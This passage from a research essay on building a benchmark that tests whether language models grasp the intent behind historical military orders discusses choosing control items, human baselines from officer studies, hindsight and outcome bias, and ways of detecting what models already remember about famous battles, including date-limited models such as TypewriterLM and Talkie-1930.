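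However, the designer largely settles the answer by choosing which messages to include. Short looks obtuse if the packet omits Miles's message, and sensible if it omits the instruction about reconnaissance. The surviving text of Miles's message is also marked as a paraphrase, so a scoring key should not depend on the difference between "probable" and "possible". Later testimony is plentiful but of limited use for the packet. Clausen (1945) was still sending the Secretary of War additional evidence in September 1945, nearly four years after the attack.

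### Leyte Gulf: "will be formed"

In October 1944 American troops landed on Leyte, in the Philippines, protected by two fleets. Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet carried the troops ashore and guarded the southern approach, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Calmness, Courage, and Efficiency*. William Halsey's Third Fleet, which was more powerful, was supposed to deal with the Japanese navy if it came out. Kinkaid answered to General MacArthur and Halsey to Admiral Nimitz, and *Kinkaid of the Seventh Fleet* states that nobody on the scene commanded both of them. MacArthur also insisted that Kinkaid's messages to Halsey pass through his headquarters first. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf in Detail* describes how, at some key points, each admiral knew what the other was doing only by intercepting his signals.

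On 24 October a strong Japanese force was heading for San Bernardino Strait, north of the landing. At 3.12 p.m. Halsey sent his fleet a battle plan for fighting it. Under the plan, which Naval Gazing's *The World Wonders* quotes, a group of battleships and escorts "will be formed as Task Force 34". Kinkaid was not an addressee, but his fleet intercepted the message, and he concluded that the battleships would guard the strait. Nimitz and the White House Map Room, who were addressees, thought so too.

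At about ten past five Halsey made clear by voice radio that the force would form only when he gave the word, but Kinkaid's fleet did not hear the message. That night Halsey took all his available ships north after a decoy force of Japanese carriers, leaving the strait unguarded. The Japanese battleships came through it during the night and in the morning attacked a group of Kinkaid's small escort carriers. They sank one carrier and three of its escorts before turning back.

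The evidence for what Halsey meant is good. In *Report of Operations of Task Force Thirty-Four*, Vice Admiral Willis Lee (1944) recorded that Halsey had said the force would form "when directed" by him if the enemy came out. Lee was well placed to know, since he was to command the force. He wrote the report in December, after the battle, and submitted it through Halsey, which might be a reason for caution. But he had also questioned Halsey's staff that night about the danger from the strait, so he was probably not just protecting Halsey. *Battle Summary No 40*, a naval staff history, gives the same account of Halsey's intention, but it cites Lee's report and so isn't independent evidence.

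In military orders "will" often expresses a command, so "will be formed" can mean that the ships should form up now, but it can also describe what they are to do if something happens. Weapons and Warfare suggests a subtler mistake. Kinkaid, Nimitz and others assumed that Halsey would order the plan carried out, so they may have understood correctly that "will be formed" described a plan. When Halsey reported in the evening that he was going north with three groups, they could take this to mean the three carrier groups, with the battleships staying behind, because by then they believed the planned force existed.

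Nimitz had told Halsey that if he got the chance to destroy a major part of the enemy fleet, doing so "becomes the primary task". Anyone who knew of that sentence had some reason to doubt that Halsey would leave his battleships behind while he went after carriers.

Kinkaid was not careless either. According to the U.S. Navy's *Preliminary Action Report of Engagements in Leyte Gulf and off Samar Island* (1944), which he submitted in November, he asked Halsey whether he was guarding the strait but received the answer only when the Japanese were already attacking. He had also ordered searches for that night and the following dawn. One of his flying boats flew through the strait in the dark but happened to miss the Japanese. He took most of the steps that a scoring key could include, though perhaps too late.

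This case allows a clear question, "Is Task Force 34 guarding the strait, and how do you know?" The correct answer at that point is that the message does not establish whether it is. But the message was not an order to Kinkaid, so the item would test what a reader may infer from someone else's plan. That skill is related to finding the intent behind an instruction, but is not quite the same.

### Why the test also needs orders that worked

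Historians know these orders so well because a disaster followed, or something close to one. *Pearl Harbor Hearings V39* lists seven separate inquiries into that attack in its table of contents. Most orders are presumably understood by everyone involved, and those don't lead to inquiries. Willis Lee's report contains several of these from the morning of 25 October. At 7.55 Halsey told the battleships to head towards the enemy at 20 knots, and they changed speed at 7.56. At 8.32 he ordered them to increase to 25 knots, and they did so at 8.35.

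A test made only of famous failures has a serious flaw, which is easiest to see by asking what might have prevented each failure.

| Order | What went wrong | A question that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Balaclava | The words fitted two sets of guns | Which guns? |
| Gettysburg | The sender did not say how much he wanted the hill | How much may I risk for it? |
| Chickamauga | The sender was wrong about his own line | Brannan is still here. Should I move? |
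| Hawaii | The recipient prepared for one danger among several, and nobody corrected him | Is sabotage the danger you mean? |
| Leyte Gulf | Readers took a plan for a settled fact | Has the force formed? |

A model that treated the obvious reading of every order as suspect, and queried every order, could score five out of five without understanding any of them. If the designer added five orders whose obvious reading was correct, and marked needless queries as wrong, the same model would score five out of ten. The added orders are controls, included to catch a model that gets the right answers through a habit unrelated to the case.

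Halsey's instructions about speed would be poor controls because they can be read only one way. A better control comes from earlier the same night. In a short order at 2.40 a.m., Halsey told his carrier commander, Marc Mitscher, to form Task Force 34 ten miles north of the main fleet. Mitscher passed the order on at 2.53, and Lee's ships began to leave their formations and assemble. Halsey wanted the battleships where he had said, ahead of the carriers, to engage the Japanese ships after the air strikes. A model that looks too hard for hidden meanings might conclude that he wanted them to turn south, because the original plan had been to use them against the Japanese coming through the strait, and we now know they were needed there. The result wouldn't help a model infer his intent either, since Lee reported that the force neither inflicted nor suffered any damage.

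The famous cases also have in common that the recipient was wrong, at least in the version people remember. A model asked to judge the recipient's conduct could therefore be correct by condemning him every time, so the test also needs some recipients who were right to depart from their orders.

Vice Admiral Kiyohide Shima's mission in mid-October 1944 is a promising example. Shortly before the landing on Leyte, Japanese aircraft crippled two American cruisers, and the pilots claimed to have sunk far more ships than they had. Halsey had the cruisers towed away slowly as bait, with two light carriers among the ships covering them. Shima left Japan with two heavy cruisers and some destroyers to finish off the damaged cruisers. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, he quickly concluded that the pilots' claims were wildly inflated and went home. The Japanese aircraft sent against the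 same bait suffered very heavy losses.

Like Wood at Chickamauga, Shima had a mission that rested on a false belief at headquarters, but Shima acted on his doubts. The scoring key should give credit for those doubts and the evidence behind them, but no extra credit for avoiding Halsey's trap unless Shima had some sign of it. Before using the case, a designer would also need to get the text of his orders and check that nobody had recalled him. If someone had, he was simply obeying when he turned back, and the item would belong with the orders that people understood.

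## Experiments with people: shared intent and the effect of a known outcome

Lee is no longer alive to say how badly he wanted Cemetery Hill, but researchers can ask living officers what they intend by an order before anyone acts on it. They can then measure how often competent people grasp what their commander wants. Psychologists have also studied how people's judgement changes once they know how a decision turned out. This matters because anyone who writes a scoring key for a famous order already knows the outcome.

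### Four battalions and 32 responses

*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes an army headquarters as one case of remote supervision, in which someone writes plans that people elsewhere must adapt when local events don't fit them. To see how well this works, Shattuck, a US Army officer, ran a planning exercise with four active battalions.

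Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back to him. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

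Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion, both describing unexpected developments. In the first, something prevented the companies from carrying out their assigned task, although they could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate goal. In the second, they had finished the task easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then gave their responses, and the battalion commander judged whether they matched what he had expected.

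The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses (53%) matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misunderstood the information and reached the expected action by coincidence. In three others, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the figure falls to 11 of 32 (34%).

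The company commanders who succeeded began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred to the statement of intent. The others generally did not mention it. A few wanted more information before acting, and some stuck to their assigned mission while something more important happened nearby. Sometimes the two officers understood a doctrinal term differently, much like the trouble over "close up on" and "support" at Chickamauga.

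### An answer recorded before anyone acts

Shattuck's commanders stated what they had intended before they saw any response and when nobody had died. No archive contains an answer key like this. Raglan, for example, explained his order only after the charge.

The answer key is imperfect because the commanders gave their expected responses after reading the situation reports, not when they wrote their orders. Some may have been deciding for the first time what they would want, rather than recalling what they had in mind when they issued the order. These responses are probably still the right thing to ask a subordinate to predict, since intent only becomes important when the plan no longer fits the situation.

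His role as judge is a bigger problem. He had written the order, so a mismatch reflected on him as well as on his subordinate, and he had some reason to be generous. If the commander's intent covers a range of acceptable solutions, as General Brown's diagram suggests, the three responses that differed from his own may still have deserved their marks. But the three coincidences should not have counted, at least in a test of interpretation, and removing only those gives 14 of 32, or 44%. It would be better for the commander to write down in advance the range of responses he would accept, and for someone else to do the comparing.

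A mismatch also doesn't show who was at fault. Shattuck thought the statements of intent contained enough information to settle each case, but this was his own judgement. He also observed a brigade commander who took pride in his clear statements of intent but had written a long one that mostly told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify it, he replied with some irritation that if this battalion did not get its part right, another task force would not get through. That task force was the brigade's main effort, so the reply was arguably a better statement of intent than the written one.

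### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test items as the model. Shattuck's 53% is not a baseline for a model tested on other items, because the rate depends on how difficult the situation reports were and how strictly the judges compared the answers. A different set of items could easily produce 30% or 80%, so a model that matched a commander's intent 60% of the time would not necessarily be better than the average captain. The sample was also small. Even if the 32 responses had been independent, 53% would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 36% to 69%. They were not independent, because they came from 16 officers and four judges.

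The study does at least suggest that a designer should not assume a competent reader would get every item right. Trained officers who had the written order and a week to study it often failed to do what their commander wanted, so a model that misses half the items may be doing no worse than the people it is supposed to assist.

The choice of people for the baseline also matters, because a subordinate who has worked with a commander may know things about him that are not in any order. Shattuck found no sign that this familiarity helped, although his company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for periods ranging from one week to 21 months. His sample of sixteen officers is too small to rule out an effect.

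In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) assumed that it matters how well subordinates know their leader, and tried to help them get to know him faster. They distinguish explicit intent, which the leader states, from implicit intent, which is everything he expects but doesn't say. In one of their scenarios, the leader's stated intent is "Mission first. People always." A soldier then asks him whether to tell a comrade that the comrade's wife has been flirting with men in a bar. The stated intent is not much help here, so a subordinate would need to know the leader to guess his answer.

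Orvis and colleagues had 166 soldiers in 49 teams discuss scenarios with their leaders for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, the subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leader's more closely than before. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may come from answering similar questions twice. Some teams were also formed for the study under a randomly chosen leader, so it is less clear whether the result would hold in a real company.

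If talking to the commander helps, a model given only the information packet should be compared with officers given only the packet. Alternatively, both could be given more information. For Balaclava, the designer could add Lucan's account of asking Raglan for more discretion after the Alma and getting no reply.

Officers also read military history, and many would recognise the Balaclava order immediately, so their scores would partly measure what they remembered. They would know how the charge ended, too, and experiments suggest that this knowledge is hard to set aside.

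### The campaign against the Gurkhas

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that established hindsight bias. Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced him because it showed how people blamed the naval commander there for missing signals buried in noise.

In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on a British campaign that began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage explained that the Gurkhas were few but brave, that the British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and that their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that gave one of the outcomes as what had really happened. For three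 of these groups the sentence was false. (The British won.)

Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, against 57.2% among those told that it had happened. Students told a false ending also rated that ending as more likely. Fischhoff tested three cases besides the Gurkhas (a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy), and in all 24 comparisons students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

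This could be reasonable, because learning that the British won tells someone about British armies and may justify revising an estimate. So in the second experiment Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the third he asked students who knew the outcome to guess the answers of students who did not. The average rises were 9.2 and 8.7 points, not significantly smaller than in the first experiment.

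The Gurkha case on its own is less tidy:

| Outcome the students were told | Rise when simply told | Rise when asked to ignore it | Rise when guessing others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 23.4 | 0.4 | 13.0 |
| Gurkha victory | 17.1 | −1.8 | 18.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 15.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 14.7 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

In the only military case, students who were asked to ignore the outcome mostly did so. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20. But the third experiment is closer to the task of a key writer, who has to work out how things looked to someone else, and there the effect of knowing the outcome mostly returned.

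FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a record of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the work, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. Both failed attempts also looked at symptoms of depression, so they may come from related projects. Hindsight bias probably exists, but a test designer shouldn't expect it to add ten points to every judgement.

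### The same decision with a different result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by stating the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and probably add five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The patient recovers in one version and dies in the other.

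Twenty students rated 15 such cases on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. They gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias.

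Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. Most participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and they still rated the successful decision higher. Calling the majority biased is perhaps a little unfair, because they were applying a standard they accepted. People recruited to mark answers about old battles may therefore not share the designer's idea of a good decision.

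Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey note that when a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result may be a reason to suspect that the decision maker ignored a visible danger. Historians are often in this position. The losses of the Light Brigade are some evidence about where the Russian guns were, and therefore about what Lucan could have seen or heard of. A historian can use the losses to assemble the information packet, but once the packet is settled, they should have no further effect on the mark.

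### Officers judging other officers

Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave officers in the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military case. The decision maker obeyed his orders in two versions, and in the other two he disobeyed them to do what the situation properly required. One decision of each kind succeeded and one failed.

The officers, whose profession requires them to evaluate decisions like these, thought the successful decisions were more justified and better reasoned, and they had a higher opinion of the men who made them. Whether the man had obeyed affected how much the result changed the rewards and punishments they thought suitable. The versions were otherwise identical.

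A second study, *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions* (Lipshitz and Barak, 1995), found that failure affected officers' evaluations more than success did. This is a problem for a test built on misread orders, since most of the famous ones ended badly. If the Union line at Chickamauga had held, Wood's decision to obey the same order might well look like sound discipline.

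### The expert who already knows

An expert who writes a key for Balaclava is in the same position as Fischhoff's informed students, or a worse one. The expert has known the outcome for years and has read many books that explain it, whereas the students had learned it from a single sentence a few minutes earlier.

The comparison is limited because Fischhoff's students estimated how likely an event was rather than interpreting an order. But he also asked them to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage, which is closer to preparing a test item. In one group, students told that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among those told nothing and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's remark that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event.

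The clue in the Balaclava order is the phrase "carrying away", which may seem more obvious to someone who knows which guns Raglan meant than it did to Lucan. An expert who is right about Raglan's intent could therefore overestimate how easy it was to infer, and write an answer key that treats missing the clue as carelessness when many sensible readers would miss it.

### What has helped

Warning people not to let a known outcome affect their judgment seems to have little effect. Fischhoff's students could not reliably ignore an outcome when he asked them to, and people who believe outcomes are irrelevant are still influenced by them.

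Expertise does not reliably prevent these biases either. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) ran two studies with 1,729 participants in all. Legal professionals who knew that a company had gone bankrupt judged the bankruptcy more foreseeable and the director's actions worse than those who did not know. Strohmaier and colleagues also cite a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which found no difference in hindsight bias between experts and other people. There are exceptions, such as a study they mention in which judges deciding whether the police had good grounds for a search were able to disregard what the search found.

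Changing the procedure has worked somewhat better. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and her co-authors reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before they evaluated the decision. Similarly, the person writing an answer key could first write down what the recipient thought the order was for, and why.

Showing people both endings may also help. In Baron and Hershey's experiment each student saw the success and the failure, and many remembered their first rating and simply repeated it. The gap for the physician in the heart case was 0.90 there, against 1.36 when Aiyer and colleagues showed each person one ending. The two groups of people were very different, though, so this is only a hint. Someone marking answers about Chickamauga could read a version in which the line holds as well as the real one. (Whether models used as graders need the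 same treatment is a separate question.)

The only sure way to stop a known outcome from affecting people's judgment is to keep it from them, as Fischhoff did with his first group. For a famous order, the designer has to find officers who don't know the battle or won't recognise it in disguise, or else stage a new order. A historian still has to prepare the packet and supply the evidence of what Raglan meant, because an officer who has never heard of Balaclava probably doesn't know the Queen's Regulations of 1854 either.

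Before learning what happened, the officers could say which facts in the packet seem important and which actions they would consider reasonable. If most of them overlook "carrying away" and send the cavalry down the valley, the key can still give the captured guns as Raglan's meaning, but it should not present that meaning as obvious.

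## What models remember about famous events

A test designer can, in principle, find officers who have never heard of Balaclava. But a commercial language model has usually finished its training before anyone thinks of testing it on old orders, so the designer has to work with whatever it has already learned. Telling the model to forget doesn't help much. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites an experiment in which instructing a model to ignore what it knew left a 52% gap between pretended and real ignorance. The designer therefore needs to find out what the model remembers and which of those memories would help it with the test.

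### Text, outcome, verdict and moral

A model may have memorised four things about an order: its text, its outcome, the verdict historians reached on it, and the moral that teachers usually draw from it. Remembering the text lets the model recognise the case. Knowing the outcome puts it in the same position as Fischhoff's students who had read that the British won. Remembering the verdict undermines the test most, because the verdict is more or less the scoring key. A model that has read that Raglan meant the captured guns can give that answer without noticing the words "carrying away".

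A model's memory of an event's moral is harder to detect. The usual lesson of Balaclava is that orders should be clear and that anyone who receives an unclear one should ask. A model that has learned this lesson may ask for clarification of every order it gets, a habit that controls are meant to expose.

What the model remembers may also be wrong. Popular accounts of Gettysburg present a sentence from Lee's later report as the order he gave Ewell, so a model that recites that sentence has memorised wording Ewell never received.

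LLMpedia's *Charge of the Light Brigade* is an example of such recall. LLMpedia is an encyclopedia that language models write from memory, and GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote this article. It includes the correct date, the outcome (a frontal assault on artillery with heavy losses), and the verdict that the cavalry acted on a "misconstrued directive". It also mentions disputes over the wording and over the aides who carried the orders. It includes a moral, listing "a case study in communication failure" among the ways people have interpreted the charge, but it contains no phrase from any of the orders.

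Some of the mistakes are obvious. The article gives the place as "Valley of the Alma? (disputed)", although the battle of the Alma took place a month earlier, and it lists "Sevastian??" among the British commanders. A less obvious but more important mistake is about whose guns were involved. The article says that Raglan's orders referred to capturing Russian guns and that the cavalry was supposed to seize Russian guns on the Causeway Heights, but the guns on the heights were captured British ones. A model answering from this memory would sound well informed but get the main question wrong.

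One article by GPT-5-mini, a small model, is weak evidence of how much today's best models know, and nobody asked it to quote the order. But the article does show that a model can have one of the four kinds of memory without another, so a designer who checks for only one may miss the others.

### Completing a passage

The most direct way to test whether a model has memorized a text is to remove part of it and ask the model to fill the gap. The missing part must be something that can't be worked out from the rest. Given "try to prevent the enemy" from the Balaclava order, a model could produce "carrying away the guns" without having memorized it. It would be very unlikely to produce the details that follow, horse artillery and then French cavalry on Lucan's left, by guessing.

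In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used this method to check their own benchmark, which asks models to answer questions as writers from 1831 to 1930 might have. They picked 16 source books with invented or very obscure names, gave four models passages of about 100 words with one name missing, and asked for the name. The models got none right in 240 attempts. The researchers then made the test multiple choice and found no relation between how well a model identified a book's names and how well it did on benchmark questions taken from that book.

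This result should not reassure anyone about Balaclava, because Underwood and colleagues deliberately avoided well-known authors. Earlier work they cite found the most memorisation in books that are often quoted on the web, and people often quote famous orders. The result is more useful as a hint about where to look for test material. A routine order in a regimental history may be in the training data, but if hardly anyone has repeated it, the model may be unable to recall it.

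Failing to complete a passage doesn't prove that a model has no information about the case. It may be unable to reproduce the wording but still able to report how the battle ended.

### Recalling an outcome from a date

Testing whether models remember outcomes requires a different method. Arunkumar and colleagues study models that forecast the economy using old documents from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. To find out whether such models already remember what the economy did next, they gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%, according to the first official estimate. They did this for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024.

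They scored the answers by AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that the model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter with growth above 2% than for a randomly chosen quarter with growth below 2%. A tie counts as half. Perfect memory gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. With five quarters of each kind, there would be 25 pairs, and a model that ranked 16 correctly would have an AUC of 0.64.

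Nothing in the prompt helps with the answer, so any AUC well above 0.5 looks like memory. However, some models also scored above 0.5 on outcomes they could not have known. The researchers tested ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text up to the end of a particular year. The version that stops in 2011 scored 0.64. It could have seen 47 of the 100 outcomes, but it still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards. The version that stops in 2019 scored 0.70 on the 21 quarters after its cutoff, although with so few quarters the true value could be between about 0.53 and 0.89.

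A model may tend to answer "above" for some kinds of date, and strong growth was more common in some periods than in others, so its answers can match the actual figures without any memory of them. In a second test, the models had to identify whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered its interest rate on a given date. A set of models that could not have learned the answers scored 0.79 on 31 dates. The researchers could not explain this score and drew no conclusions from the test.

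Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for orders too. A model that rates cavalry charges as more likely to end badly than naval landings could rank many pairs of orders correctly even if none of them appeared in its training data. A model's accuracy is evidence of memory only if it scores higher on the same items than models whose training data could not have included the outcomes.

By that standard the modern models did remember something. Arunkumar and colleagues tested seven, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). They scored from 0.66 to 0.83. As a baseline, the researchers put each question to the ChronoGPT version whose training text stopped before the year in question, and together these versions scored 0.48. Six of the seven modern models were clearly better. But the ChronoGPT version with training text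 up to the end of 2024, which could have covered nearly every outcome, scored 0.64, and none of the modern models was reliably ahead of it after correction for multiple comparisons. It is still unclear whether the larger models remember more than a small one that had the same chance to learn the outcomes.

A model may also remember an event without using that memory in its answer. When the researchers added the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to a growth forecast, readings from models that could have learned the outcomes in training improved the forecast by at most 3.4%, and the experiment was too small to detect an improvement below about 8.8%. Similarly, a model may be able to say how the battle of Leyte Gulf ended and still base its answer on the information packet. A recall test can identify the orders for which memory might help, but it can't show that memory affected the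 answers.

### Guessing whether a model saw a text

Membership inference uses the probability a model assigns to each successive word of a text to try to determine whether the text was in its training data. One common score, Min-K%, is the average log probability of the 20% of words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. In theory, if even those words had fairly high probabilities, the text was probably in the training data.

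The theory failed on the Federal Reserve documents. Average word probability, used as a measure of familiarity, was no higher for documents from before a ChronoGPT model's cutoff, which may have been in its training data, than for later ones, which certainly were not. It was usually lower for the earlier documents, because the Federal Reserve's language has changed over the decades.

OLMo-2, one of the modern models, allowed a better check because its training text is searchable. Arunkumar and colleagues searched it for 14-word strings from each document and found almost all of the short policy statements published up to 2022 (183 of 189) but far fewer of the meeting minutes (69 of 183). Min-K% distinguished statements from minutes well, with an AUC of 0.83. But when they compared documents of the same type from the same year, its AUC for distinguishing those in the training text from the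 rest was 0.54, which is consistent with chance, so the scores had reflected the documents' period and type.

Airey's hurried note of 1854, which has "Attily" for artillery, would be hard to test with this method because it would probably look less familiar than a tidy modern order, even to a model trained on hundreds of copies of it. Comparing it with other notes that Raglan's staff wrote that autumn would be fairer. Searching the training text would be better still, where a developer permits it, but an exact search would miss the versions that leave out "follow the enemy" and every page that explains what Raglan meant without quoting him.

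### Memory and foresight in astronomy

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) looks for signs of memory in a model's answers. In the experiments, a system is given only papers from before a cutoff date and proposes research questions about the atmospheres of distant planets. A language model then judges whether later papers took up each question, answered it, or overturned the belief behind it. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, could do well at this task either by reasoning from the early papers or by remembering the later ones.

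Mao first kept the cutoff at the end of 2020 and varied the source of the questions, using three sets of 125. GPT-4.1 wrote one set from a sample of the papers. For the other two, a simple program without a language model found pairs of papers that contradicted each other, and either GPT-4.1 or a fixed template turned each contradiction into a question.

| Source of the questions | Taken up later | Answered | Premise overturned |
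|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Program, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Program, worded by a template | 77% | 25% | 2% |

GPT-4.1 alone predicted the topics astronomers would discuss, but its questions were so broad that later work rarely answered them. Only 5% of the questions named a specific planet or star.

He then moved the cutoff to 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, using about 50 questions from each source each time. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, so memory could have helped it with the first three cutoffs but hardly with the last. Yet later papers answered 14.7% of the questions it wrote for the first three cutoffs and 16.0% of those it wrote for the last. The last cutoff also had a shorter follow-up period, which should have lowered its figure further. Two results faintly suggested memory. The only two beliefs that GPT-4.1's questions helped to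 overturn came from the 2010 cutoff, which left the most time for the reversals to appear in its training data. Its questions were also worded slightly more like later papers when those papers fell within its training period.

Mao concludes that memory made the model's output relevant without giving it specific foresight. This is plausible, but with so few questions per date, a modest effect of memory could easily go unnoticed. The percentages also depend heavily on who applies the labels, since two people who labelled a sample agreed only slightly better than chance.

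GPT-4.1's questions, like the LLMpedia article, are relevant but vague. A model with a general memory of Balaclava could write a fluent paragraph about ambiguous orders and quarrelling commanders that never identifies the guns. A scoring key should give marks only to answers that identify the guns and the phrase that points to them. Even then, a large model may well remember the answer, because many books explain which guns Raglan meant. The astronomers' questions did not have this problem, because nobody had yet answered them at the cutoff.

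### Models that stop at a date

A chronologically consistent model is trained only on text written before a fixed date, so its training data contains no accounts of later events. Most of these models, including ChronoGPT, have cutoffs in 1999 or later, so their training data could include accounts of every order discussed here. A few have much earlier cutoffs.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. To teach the model to answer questions without bringing in modern language, they built the example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passages.

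Talkie-1930 is larger, with 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026; Willison, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). The text includes books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its developers turned it into a chatbot using questions and answers extracted from reference works of the same period.

Luo and colleagues tested both models on 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025, all of which a modern model could describe and date. In the table, the lower percentage is the share of answers that gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The higher percentage also includes answers that gave such information without the right year. The figures are for the chat version of each model that scored best on the stricter measure.

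| Model | Parameters | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 7.24 billion | 6.2% to 20.3% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% to 53.3% | 0.0% to 0.9% |

The leaks are small, but this is weak evidence that the models saw little text from after their cutoffs, because they recall so little even of what they were trained on. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured surprise, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the description of an event. Surprise rose around each historical model's cutoff and stayed higher for later events, while for a modern model it stayed flat.

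Some later information got into the training data. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to periodicals that had begun before 1913, whose later volumes the library had filed under the date of the first. Talkie-1930 could name the American president of 1936.

Leaks aside, both models lack the knowledge of the Hawaii and Leyte orders that would spoil the test, but this is not true for the older orders. TypewriterLM's training text includes records of parliamentary debates, and some of its conversational training dialogues come from debates between 1853 and 1864. Lucan read his orders to the Lords in March 1855, so the model may have trained on the best source for the scoring key, although, given its score on events before 1913, it may not recall that source. The historical models that Luo and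 colleagues compared all have cutoffs of 1875 or later, so none can provide a baseline without possible memory of Balaclava.

### A baseline for the deployed model

If a 1913 model correctly interprets Halsey's message about Task Force 34, it must have used the packet and its general knowledge of language and war, or been right by luck. Its score on orders written after 1913 therefore shows how well a model can interpret orders without remembering them. Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT for the same purpose.

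But a date-limited model can't stand in for the model an army would deploy, because it is much weaker. *Chronologic* has 866 questions on English writing from 1831 to 1930, the period that Talkie-1930 should know best. When models had to write their own answers, the chat version of Talkie-1930 scored 22.6 out of 100 on questions of knowledge and inference, against 96.1 for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 6.3 on filling in missing phrases and sentences, against 93.0 for GPT-6 Astra. If Talkie-1930 misread Halsey's message, it would probably be because the task was too hard for it, and we would learn nothing about GPT-6 Astra.

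Talkie-1930 did better on a test that did not require writing. Underwood and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to an authentic answer compared with several wrong ones. Talkie-1930 came first among the seven models tested, which did not include the leading commercial systems. A designer could test orders the same way, by presenting two readings and checking which one the model gives a higher probability. The designer would have to test both models in a comparison this way, but many commercial models do not allow a meaningful measurement.

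Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, faced the problem of unequal models in a different kind of study. They had 240 people talk to either Talkie-1930 or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements, to see whether this changed their belief that people used to be more moral. On a seven-point scale, the perceived decline in moral values shrank by 0.87 points among those who talked to Talkie-1930 and by 0.08 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. The 1930 cutoff may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in style and ability. Yakura and colleagues write that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff, so they attribute the effect to the combined differences. They also ask anyone using such a model to check the complete system for later information, which can enter through prompts and safety filters as well. They kept free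 conversation short, partly because Talkie-1930 loses coherence in long exchanges, which would also be a problem with a long information packet.

### Subtracting the difference in skill

The two models are unequal, but a designer can try to subtract the difference between them. Suppose a modern model and a 1913 model each interpret 50 orders from before 1913 and 50 from after. The numbers in this table are invented.

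| | Orders before 1913 | Orders after 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern model | 78% | 80% |
| 1913 model | 48% | 34% |
| Gap | 30 points | 46 points |

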